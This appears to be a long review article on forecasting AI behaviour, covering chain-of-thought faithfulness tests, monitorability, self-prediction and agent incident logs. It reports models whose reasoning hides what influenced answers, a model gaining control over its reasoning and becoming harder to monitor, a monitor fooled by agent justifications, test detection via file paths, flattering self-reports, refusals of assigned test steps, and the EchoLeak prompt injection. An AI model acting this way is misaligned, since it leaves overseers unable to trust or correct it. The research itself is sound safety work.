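The forecaster starts as a copy of the model whose behavior it predicts, plus a small network that outputs the score. Training adjusts both. To forecast consistency, the small network combines information from the whole run into one number. Forecasting counterfactual sensitivity requires a score for each part of the prompt, but activations on the prompt can't reflect reasoning that comes later. The researchers therefore add a second copy of the prompt after the answer and read the scores there.

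They compared the forecasters with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same runs and estimated the same quantities without training. The questions were claims to check against Wikipedia, logic puzzles and maths word problems, though the smaller model did only the first two. These are the rank correlations with the measured values, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is guessing:

| Model studied | Forecast | Behaviour Forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
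|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | Counterfactual sensitivity | 0.731 | 0.672 | 0.690 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | Rerun consistency | 0.571 | 0.305 | 0.308 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Counterfactual sensitivity | 0.653 | 0.417 | 0.522 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Rerun consistency | 0.740 | 0.224 | 0.267 |

For OLMo, the forecaster's lead is small on counterfactual sensitivity and large on rerun consistency. The lead on rerun consistency comes mostly from the logic puzzles, where the forecaster scored 0.627 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.069. Opus 4.6 did slightly better on the Wikipedia claims (0.607 against 0.580), and no method did well on the maths problems.

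Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning text carries information about future behaviour that an ordinary reader misses. Their ablations, in which they removed parts of the method one at a time, support this only for rerun consistency. Removing the reasoning lowered the consistency score from 0.568 to 0.316 but barely changed the score for counterfactual sensitivity, from 0.723 to 0.714, although they describe both losses as substantial. In the counterfactual task, the prompt and the answer seem to contain nearly everything the forecaster used.

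Training also explains some of the forecasters' lead. A forecaster trained on the prompt alone scored 0.348 for consistency, slightly higher than GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which were given the whole run. It had learned which kinds of question make OLMo inconsistent, while GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 had no examples to learn this from. Giving them examples would have made the comparison fairer.

Starting from OLMo's own weights also helped. A forecaster with the same architecture but random initial weights scored 0.534 for counterfactual sensitivity and 0.477 for consistency. Training only the extra network and leaving the copy of OLMo unchanged gave scores of 0.245 and 0.475.

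A forecaster uses less than one ten-thousandth as much computation per run as the two large readers, not counting the repeated runs that produce its training labels. It also needs labels for each new kind of question. A forecaster trained on the Wikipedia claims and maths problems scored 0.005 for consistency on the logic puzzles, and 0.438 after further training on puzzles. The models studied have 7 billion and 2 billion parameters, and the researchers capped OLMo's runs at 8,000 tokens. The results may not hold for a frontier model that works for hours, and for closed models only the developer could make the copy.

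### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Researchers test whether a chain of thought can be trusted for forecasting behaviour by planting hints. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switched answers in which the reasoning mentions the hint.

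This line of work predates reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces it to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that biased prompts changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut short and corrupted the reasoning of Claude models, and found that how much the answers depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that when hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length and detail don't show that an explanation is complete.

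Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. The models were least likely to acknowledge what Young calls consistency hints (35.5%) and hints that appealed to the user's opinion (53.9%).

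These rates depend on the grading method. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 switched answers, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, some graders agreed only slightly more often than chance. The 50-point gap between the best and worst models is too large for grading to explain, but a difference of a few points between two models means little.

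A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. But the gap may also arise because final answers are much shorter and nobody asked the models to list their influences. A customer who sees only the answer will miss most of the acknowledgements.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava object to the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a remark about a professor might lead a model to look for arguments in favour of C, and those arguments might then produce the answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed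 other measures of faithfulness. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

If the reasoning is heading towards C, a reader can predict C without knowing that the hint, a professor's remark, led the model there. But the same reader will be wrong about what the model would answer without the remark, because nothing in the reasoning connects it to the answer.

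A reader who can see the prompt has another clue. Levy and colleagues gave readers 610 runs with a hint in the prompt and asked how likely the answer was to change if the hint were removed. As a reader, Opus 4.6 reached a rank correlation of 0.768, close to the 0.800 of a trained forecaster. Reasoning text that leaves out a cause can still help a reader who knows which causes to consider.

### Tasks that need written reasoning

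Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so a model has to write out intermediate steps when a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers can perform. An agent planning a change across twenty files probably needs to write down some of the plan. A model can follow a hint such as "the professor said C" without mentioning it. Hint tests mostly measure influences like this, which need no working out, so they may understate how useful reasoning text is as a guide to complicated actions.

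Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called the readable reasoning of current models an opportunity for safety that might not last. Monitorability is how well an observer can work out particular facts about a model's behaviour from what they can see. It is a weaker standard than faithfulness because the text only needs to contain enough evidence to work out those facts, not a complete account of what caused the behaviour.

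Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, designed a set of tests for it. A second model, the monitor, answers questions about a run, such as whether a hint affected the answer, which theorem a proof used, or whether a programming agent cheated on its tests. The score multiplies two rates:

score = (share of true cases that the monitor catches) × (share of other cases that it clears)

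A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags at random half the time scores 0.25. Monitors did better when they read the chain of thought than when they read only the model's actions, and longer chains were generally easier to monitor.

These tests show that the reasoning contains evidence, but the monitor usually gets the whole chain at once, so the tests don't show how many sentences before an action the evidence appears. An operator who wants to step in needs to run the same test on partial chains, as Kortukov and colleagues did with their probes.

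In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information (*Safety overview*, 2026). With GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, Astra's reasoning scored lower at most lengths (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

Most of the decline comes from shorter reasoning. At the same effort setting, Astra writes less reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often writes none or almost none. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, the gap mostly disappeared for longer reasoning. It remained in two tests, one on destructive actions and one in which a patient's stated opinion influenced answers to health questions. In the health test, the opinion changed how often Astra gave each answer, but Astra justified its answers with reasoning that seemed independent of the opinion.

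Astra's final answers, by contrast, disclosed more about that influence than its predecessor's did, and monitors given only actions and outputs scored higher on Astra overall. Monitors given everything still generally scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra can also do much more without written reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggesting that the tasks a model can complete this way may have become about ten times longer. If so, more outcomes will be settled before the model writes anything, and forecasters will have to predict them from the prompt and the activations. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning that a task requires, so the text should remain informative for tasks that need written reasoning.

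Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. As recently as March, OpenAI published a study called *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The company says it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning during training and is still investigating why Astra has more control. It based its warnings largely on tests in which it told Astra to avoid detection. It reports that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor in other tests.

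Later work suggests that Astra is part of a trend. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that models that predict text better before any further training also reason better without writing. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Neither ability measures monitorability directly, but the researchers expect that as models improve, they will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. AISI, which tests models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

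More reasoning text doesn't always help the monitor. Exame describes a simulated AISI test in which the newer GPT-6.2 Astra checked runs by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of violations when given only the actions and 51% when also given the full reasoning. OpenAI has not said how many runs this covers or why the monitor got worse. OpenAI had temporarily required AISI to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning, and AISI points out that models from the same family may share blind spots. The agent's justifications may also have led the monitor to pass actions it would otherwise have flagged.

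Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning helps predict its output. This stage uses no labels or monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor. The method improved monitorability in three models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. On other models, it helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses. However, the method rewards reasoning that predicts the output even if the reasoning doesn't name what caused that output.

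## Can a model say in advance what it will do?

The easiest way to forecast a model's behaviour is to ask it. An airline considering a model for its help desk could ask the model how often it would break the refund rules if a passenger kept pushing. The airline would get a fluent answer within seconds, without needing old conversations, the model's weights or labelled examples.

That answer could be accurate for two reasons. It may rest on general knowledge of how AI assistants behave and the assumption that this model is typical. Or the model may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider lacks even after studying the same records of its behaviour. An airline that only wants a good estimate may not care which. But general knowledge doesn't help where a model differs from others, which is when asking it would be most useful.

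In the tests by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, models' stated confidence was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, which gives some reason to doubt that a model can say in advance what it will do.

### Training a model to predict itself

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence for privileged access. The researchers gave a model a short prompt and recorded its output. In a separate conversation, they quoted the prompt and asked the model about a property of that output, such as its second character. For example, the model continued "Early in 1931, the" with "Kingdom of Nejd", so the correct answer was "i". They didn't ask for the whole output because the model could produce it just by continuing the quoted prompt. They also didn't let the model write out any reasoning before answering.

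Before training, the models did about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer. Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. For some properties, such as the third word of the output, GPT-4o still didn't beat the rule.

To test for privileged access, Binder and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own behaviour, then trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of that Llama model's behaviour. Llama predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. In a second experiment, they used further training to change how a model behaved, without training it on any descriptions of the change. Its predictions shifted to match its new behaviour. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might internally work out what it would write and then report the property it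 was asked to predict.

Models struggled with harder tasks, such as predicting properties of stories and other long outputs, and the training didn't help with related tasks such as coordinating with copies of themselves. Predicting one character or a choice between two options is also much simpler than predicting how an AI help desk will treat an angry passenger.

The 17-point gap may also have a more ordinary explanation. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models with different training data may differ in how well they do the task. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Song and colleagues found models are better at predicting models similar to themselves. Every model is most similar to itself, and once Song and colleagues allowed for this, they found no further advantage in self-prediction.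 The 2026 paper accepts that a model has an advantage because it can work with its own learned concepts, but not that the model is aware of how it processes anything. If so, a closely related model might predict its behaviour almost as well.

A later test with two models of similar size supports the sceptics. For *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built software that finds odd behaviours and edits prompts to see what causes them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 when the software renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of such edits, both on themselves and on each other. Each model predicted the effects on the other as well as the other did itself. Li and colleagues had reported privileged access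 in a narrower test with planted hints, so the question is still open.

### Mistakes on simple questions

Models without this training can mispredict their own answers even on easy problems. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, added a short misleading statement to a school maths problem. This changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. When asked whether the addition would change their answers, both models answered no.

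In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% probability that its code for a certain task would call one of Python's common built-in functions. The code did so in one of five attempts. Five is a small sample, but if the true probability were 92%, a result that low would occur in only about one in 5,000 sets of five attempts.

Zeng and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate failures. To measure how well models do overall, they use

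skill = model's score − score of a rule that ignores the particular question

Skill measures how much better a model predicts than a fixed rule, such as always giving the most common answer. If edits rarely change a model's answers, a model that always predicts "no change" has zero skill, even though it is nearly always right. Current models had some skill, but much less than they could have had. On yes-or-no questions about edits, some small and mid-sized models had more skill than several stronger ones. Reinforcement learning raised overall skill in three families of open models, though the researchers doubt that privileged access explains the gains.

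### Comparing self-reports with general knowledge

Positive skill shows that a model's answers contain information about its behaviour, but that information might apply to any AI assistant. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this by asking models about their own behaviour and then asking them the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

The researchers used nine evaluations, which covered behaviours such as lying under pressure, misusing tools, choosing wrong answers that earn more points, and discriminating by age, race or sex. The twelve models came from six labs, but only nine were distinct, because Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were each counted twice, once with reasoning and once without.

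Each evaluation has a set of conditions. In the sycophancy test, a condition is an academic subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on a different one. A forecaster predicts the rate for every condition. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. These are the averages across models and evaluations:

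| Information available | Model's forecast about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 (same question about AI agents in general) |
| The model's measured rates under other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4 reads the same record) |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 (same question about AI agents in general) |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.35 (average of other models' forecasts about themselves) |
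| Other models' measured rates under the same conditions | – | 0.53 (average of those rates) |

A model's forecast of its own behaviour is almost useless when it is based only on a description, partly because models often predict that they would do nothing wrong. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, forecast that it would give in to the user 0% of the time in every subject. A constant forecast like this scores zero because it doesn't distinguish one condition from another.

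Showing models the exact test items helped, but models did just as well when asked about AI agents in general as when asked about "you". Blandfort and Pawar have therefore shown that asking about "you" has at most a very small advantage. The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that the general question is better.

The 0.35 for other models' forecasts is somewhat inflated, because averaging several forecasts cancels some of their random errors. The researchers made a fairer comparison by checking each model's forecasts against every model's behaviour. The forecasts correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that made them and at 0.25 with that of the other models.

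The best method, at 0.53, averages the measured behaviour of the other models under the same conditions, without asking a model anything. Forecasters can use it only if somebody has already tested those models in the same situations, and it can't reveal a quirk that only one model has.

How much models have in common depends on the behaviour. Let r be the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and let c be the noise ceiling for that correlation. Then the share of reliable variation that is specific to the model is

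1 − (r / c)²

For accuracy in academic subjects, this share is only about 4%, because models mostly find the same subjects hard, so self-knowledge could hardly have improved those forecasts. The share reaches about 97% in tests where the model acts as an airline agent and a customer presses it to break the airline's policy. Self-knowledge could have helped much more in these tests, but the models' forecasts from the exact items had a correlation of only 0.11 with how often they broke the policy. The average of other models did no better, at −0.09. Both correlations are very uncertain, since the test had only seven conditions and the models saw just the opening of each conversation.

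After the researchers accounted for the average of the other models, forecasts from the exact items still had a small correlation with behaviour (0.12). This could reflect self-knowledge, or useful information in the items that the average did not capture.

### A flattering bias

Models make different predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general, mostly in their own favour. On the six evaluations that measured harmful behaviour, models that saw only a description predicted a rate for themselves 15 percentage points below the rate for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they saw the exact items. They also predicted higher scores for themselves in the academic subjects.

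Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after they had seen the test results, so somebody should repeat it. It still suggests that the airline could easily improve its question by asking the model how often a capable AI agent would break the refund rules, instead of how often the model itself would. The answer would probably be about as informative and less favorable to the model.

Models might have more information about their own faults than they report. To test this, the researchers borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects, in which people say how many behaviours on a list apply to them without saying which. The technique revealed no hidden self-knowledge in the six smaller models, which makes concealment less likely, though the researchers say they can't fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

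The three frontier models were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones. The estimated improvement in correlation was 0.02, with a margin of error from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest gain is possible. Some of these models never misbehaved in certain tests, which left nothing to predict. They used little or no reasoning, and more capable models have since come out.

### Why training moves the target

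Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the training changed how they behaved.

Suppose a model gives in to pushback 30% of the time, and a developer trains it to say "30%". The training changes the same weights that determine whether it gives in, and afterwards it does so 20% of the time. Its answer is now correct about the old model and wrong about the new one. If b is how often a model shows the behaviour, s is the rate it states, and θ₀ and θ₁ are its weights before and after training, the training teaches

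s(θ₁) = b(θ₀)

but a forecaster needs

s(θ₁) = b(θ₁)

A second round of training on the new rate could change the behaviour again. Zeng and colleagues also trained mostly on the original model's behaviour. They consider this a reasonable approximation because their training changed the weights relatively little.

This seems to conflict with Binder and colleagues' finding that when a model's behaviour changed, its predictions changed to match. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the results differ because the models had to predict different things. To predict the second character of one output, a model can use calculations it would make anyway when processing that prompt. A rate across hundreds of situations isn't present in its activations on any single prompt, so training can only teach it the rate as a fact, which goes out of date when the model changes. This explanation is plausible, but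 they haven't tested it directly.

The same distinction limits what concept-injection experiments can contribute to forecasting. In these experiments, researchers add a vector representing a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. According to Blandfort and Pawar, Anthropic reports that more capable models are better at this. But noticing something in the current activations is different from knowing how one usually behaves, and Blandfort and Pawar found no similar improvement in models' descriptions of their own behaviour.

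### Explanations as forecasts

People more often ask a model to explain a particular answer, and the explanation can also work as a forecast. If a model attributes a diagnosis of heart disease to the patient's age, a reader would expect a different diagnosis for a similar but much younger patient. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses this idea to test explanations:

1. A model reads a case, such as a description of a patient, and gives an answer and an explanation.
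2. The researchers choose a real case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first case and answer and predicts the first model's answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

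gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, the average gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Raw accuracy improved by about 4 to 11 percentage points.

Randomness in a model's answers keeps the highest achievable gain below 100%. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have achieved a gain of 78%. The actual gain was 36%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall from 100%.

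Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It went straight and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

The paper also reports evidence of privileged self-knowledge. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations produced larger gains in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The advantage is small, since the replacements provided between 88% and 95% of the gain even though the models that wrote them had no access to the first model's internals.

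Even this small advantage may not require self-knowledge. Every replacement explanation came from a different model family, and one from a similar model in the same family might have done equally well. Most of the models could also use their own reasoning text when they explained an answer. Gemma 3, the only family without such reasoning, had the smallest advantage.

### Why studies of explanations disagree

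People seem to gain much less from explanations than AI predictors do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The abstract describes the improvement as consistent, but accuracy fell for one of the seven follow-up question types and didn't change for another. Readers who become much more confident but hardly more accurate may be worse off, because they are less likely to check.

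The kind of explanation also matters. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, asked three small open models questions about short passages and had GPT-5 mini predict their answers to other questions about the same passages. A short justification written after the answer helped a little, while step-by-step reasoning helped a lot. These are the changes in accuracy from the three studies:

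| Study | Explanation | Predictor | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | Explanation given with the answer | Five AI models | +4 to +11 |
| *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* | Reasoning or justification | 28 people | +2 |
| *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* | Reasoning or justification | Weaker AI judge | About +30 |
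| *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* | Reasoning or justification | Stronger AI judge | About +15 |
| Hong and Roth | Justification after the answer | GPT-5 mini | +3 to +4 |
| Hong and Roth | Step-by-step reasoning | GPT-5 mini | +18 to +24 |

The 30-point gain probably overstates how much the weaker judge learned about the models. Without explanations, it scored 40.5% on one kind of yes-or-no question, worse than tossing a coin. The judges could apparently decline to guess, so some of the gain may come from the weaker judge guessing more often.

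Explanations can also help a judge with the task itself. When Hong and Roth gave GPT-5 mini the reasoning of Llama-3-8B, GPT-5 mini's predictions of Llama's answers improved by 24.0 points. The same reasoning improved its predictions of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from information that wasn't specific to Llama, such as whether the passage mentioned a certain office.

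Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that AI judges may also ignore an explanation and solve the task themselves. They studied explanations of small programs that sort texts into categories, so their results apply to chatbots only by analogy. The programs had misclassified half of the test texts, so a judge that always chose the correct category would predict the programs' answers 50% of the time. On several datasets, AI judges scored above 70% without seeing any explanation or examples of the program's behaviour, presumably because the same texts confused them. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

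The researchers also tried replacing the category names with meaningless labels so that judges couldn't simply classify the texts. The top-scoring explanation then only revealed which label stood for which category. A gain score partly avoids the problem of judges classifying the texts themselves, because it subtracts what the judge can do without the explanation. But an explanation can still score well because it helps the judge with the task, and a good explanation can score too low if the judge ignores it.

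Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and those claims were often wrong. Strong predictors are right more often without explanations, so a persuasive but wrong explanation can lower their accuracy more. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used predictors that were not state of the art, and acknowledges that better ones might benefit more from explanations or need them less.

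The choice of follow-up question probably explains some of the difference too. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the new case differed in one or two features from a short list, and the explanation could easily have mentioned them. The volunteers often faced a change that the explanation didn't cover. One noted that GPT-4's explanation depended on "if all conditions align", and then had to guess what GPT-4 would say when a condition changed. The volunteers did best when the follow-up question depended on a criterion that the explanation stated.

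This also helps reconcile *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* with *Strangers to Themselves*. An explanation of one answer can name the features that matter in similar cases, whereas a model that forecasts its own behaviour across many situations has no answer to start from. In both studies, though, outsiders could supply most of the useful information. The models also had no obvious incentive to mislead, unlike models trained to give false explanations.

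A hospital can use a model's explanation to decide what to test, even if it doesn't trust the explanation. If the explanation gives the patient's age as the reason for a diagnosis, the hospital can change the age in the prompt, run the model again several times, and check whether the diagnosis changes.

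## What can logs show about why an AI agent acted as it did?

The hospital can test an explanation of a diagnosis because it still has the patient's description and can give it to the model again. Explanations of an agent's actions are harder to test. By the time someone notices that an agent has deleted a folder or placed a strange order, it may have made hundreds of tool calls, and the files and websites it used may have changed. An investigator has to reconstruct the run from whatever records the developer and the customer kept.

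Suppose the hospital also uses an agent to buy supplies, and a nurse asks it for 500 boxes of gloves. The supplier sells gloves in cartons of ten boxes. The agent orders 500 cartons, and 5,000 boxes arrive. The delivery note proves that the agent ordered too many, but the mistake could have at least a dozen causes.

### What a log has to contain

Each part of a complete log answers a question that the other parts leave open:

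| Record | Question that needs it |
|---|---|
| Version of the model and the harness | Did the mistakes begin with an update? |
| System prompt | Had someone told the agent to buy in bulk? |
| Sampling settings | Would the agent usually make this mistake, or was it an unlucky draw? |
| Full context given to the model | Did the model receive the line about cartons, or had the harness cut it to save space? |
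| Tool calls and their results | Did the agent enter 500 cartons, or did the supplier's website change the quantity? |
| Permissions | Could the agent spend this much without a person's approval? |
| Times | Did the supplier start selling in cartons before or after the agent read the page? |
| Chain of thought | Did the model mention the cartons and misjudge them, or never mention them? |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* also recommends recording the state of each tool, such as the contents of the shopping basket, before and after the agent uses it. It recommends recording the inputs and outputs of every component in the harness too, which would show directly whether a filter removed the line about cartons.

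Logs also have to be kept until somebody needs them. According to the same paper, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if they broke its usage policies, while some approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing. A hospital that checks its stock every three months might discover the gloves after the record has been deleted. The paper suggests keeping complete logs for a default period, extending that period when an investigation begins, and storing logs longer for agents that handle money or other people's accounts.

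### Sorting the possible causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* borrows from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes. It groups the causes of agent incidents into three types.

System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next, including its training, its system prompt and the harness. For example, the hospital's agent might lack a check on unusually large orders. Contextual factors belong to the particular situation, such as an ambiguous request, a broken tool or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are visible failures in how the agent handles its task. As used in the paper, the term doesn't imply that agents think like people.

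The paper divides cognitive errors into four stages. In the glove order, the agent might overlook the line about cartons (observation), or notice the line but treat a carton as a box (understanding). It might work out that 50 cartons are enough but choose 500 for the discount (decision-making), or settle on 50 but type 500 (action execution). All four errors produce the same tool call, so an investigator who has the log but not the chain of thought can't tell which one occurred. Even the chain of thought may leave out what influenced the model.

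These categories suggest explanations to test but don't show which is right. In 2025, security researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* applies its framework to the public information about this flaw, called EchoLeak. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the commands hidden in the email from the user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These failures need different fixes, and only Microsoft's internal records could show which one occurred.

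Even with the internal records, a developer may not be able to explain why a model acted as it did. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025, OpenAI had full access to the model and its training history. But the company could say only that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem.

### Reading thousands of transcripts

A person can read the transcript of one glove order in a few minutes, but a developer with thousands of long runs needs a way to choose which to read. Dubois and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, have written a guide to making that choice.

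They recommend reading some transcripts before automating the analysis. A random sample shows what usually happens, but finding rare problems requires choosing transcripts more deliberately. For example, an agent that succeeds in suspiciously few steps may have found a shortcut that the test's designers didn't intend. Runs that hit a limit or produced tool errors are also worth reading. Once a reader finds an interesting moment, the few turns around it may be more useful than the rest of the transcript.

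The clue to why an agent acted as it did may also be in a tool's output rather than in anything the agent wrote. For example, error messages in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful requests, contained a file path with the word "benchmark", which a model could use to detect that it was being tested. Researchers discovered this only after the test's release.

The guide's main example is the set of cybersecurity tests in which a keyword search missed clear refusals. Agents attempted 40 tasks ten times each and scored lower than expected. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the model lacked the skill, when it had sometimes declined to perform important steps or stopped halfway. To find these refusals, the researchers built a scanner, a language model with instructions to read each transcript and put it in one of four categories:

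- no refusal
- partial refusal, in which the agent still makes real progress
- indirect refusal, in which it avoids the task without saying so
- critical refusal, in which it never attempts the task

Scanners sometimes start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it, or refuse to grade it. They also report things that aren't in the transcript, and miss details in the middle of long ones. They can favour long answers, or answers from models like themselves. Dubois and colleagues suggest splitting up long transcripts and making the scanner cite the passage that supports its verdict, so that a person can check it quickly.

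The researchers then need to compare the scanner's verdicts with labels from people, who ideally haven't seen those verdicts. The comparison has to include transcripts that the scanner did not flag, or nobody will find out what it missed. A common measure is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that show the behaviour, and recall is the share of real cases that the scanner flags. On 400 samples, the refusal scanner had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.998 and chose the correct one of the four categories 99% of the time.

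Those scores probably overstate how well the scanner would do in other uses. One researcher supplied the labels, and the team revised its definition of indirect refusal after seeing the results, then retested the scanner on the same samples. The guide also names GPT-5 as the scanner but attributes the scores to Claude Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model was tested. Refusals are also fairly easy to recognise, and the guide warns that scanners do worse on subtle behaviour.

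Precision also falls when a behaviour is rarer in real logs than in the validation set, just as most of a probe's alarms are false when the behaviour is rare. Someone has to read the flagged transcripts before drawing conclusions from them.

### Why a replay can turn out differently

An investigator with the complete log of the glove order might rerun the agent to confirm what happened. The second run may well order the right number of boxes, even though the log of the first is correct.

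The most obvious reason a rerun may differ from the original run is random sampling, which the investigator can repeat only with the original seed and a server that accepts it. The supplier's website may also have changed. The investigator can avoid this problem by giving the agent the results stored in the log, but only while the agent makes the same tool calls as before. If it opens a page that the first agent never visited, the log has no result for that page, and someone has to restore the old website or simulate it, as OpenAI did when it replayed its coding agent's runs.

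Even at temperature zero, small numerical differences can change a model's output. Computers round the results of their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. For example, a computer that keeps four digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding the other 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. The number of requests that a server processes together can change the order of a model's additions, which explains the effect of server load that Thinking Machines Lab described in September 2025.

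Such differences are tiny, and the most probable token usually stays the same. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can change which one is chosen, and all later text follows from a different word. For an agent, one different word in a command can change what a tool returns. If each of 200 steps had a 99% chance of coming out the same, the whole run would repeat only about 13% of the time.

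### From a sequence of events to a cause

A log shows that the agent read the supplier's page and then ordered too many gloves. It might have made the same order without reading the page. To find out, the investigator can run the agent many times from the logged context, then many more times with one element changed. The effect of that element is

effect = rate(logged context) − rate(context with one element changed)

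Suppose the agent orders too many gloves in 30 of 40 replays. The investigator then changes one line of the page to "each carton contains ten boxes", and the agent makes the mistake in only 2 of 40 replays. The rate falls by 70 percentage points, from 75% to 5%, with a margin of error of about 15 points. The wording of the page clearly affects how often the agent makes the mistake.

The replays also help explain the original order, although nobody can rerun it exactly. If the measured rates are accurate, at most 5% of runs would go wrong regardless of the wording, so the wording made the difference in at least 70 of every 75 mistaken orders, or about 93%.

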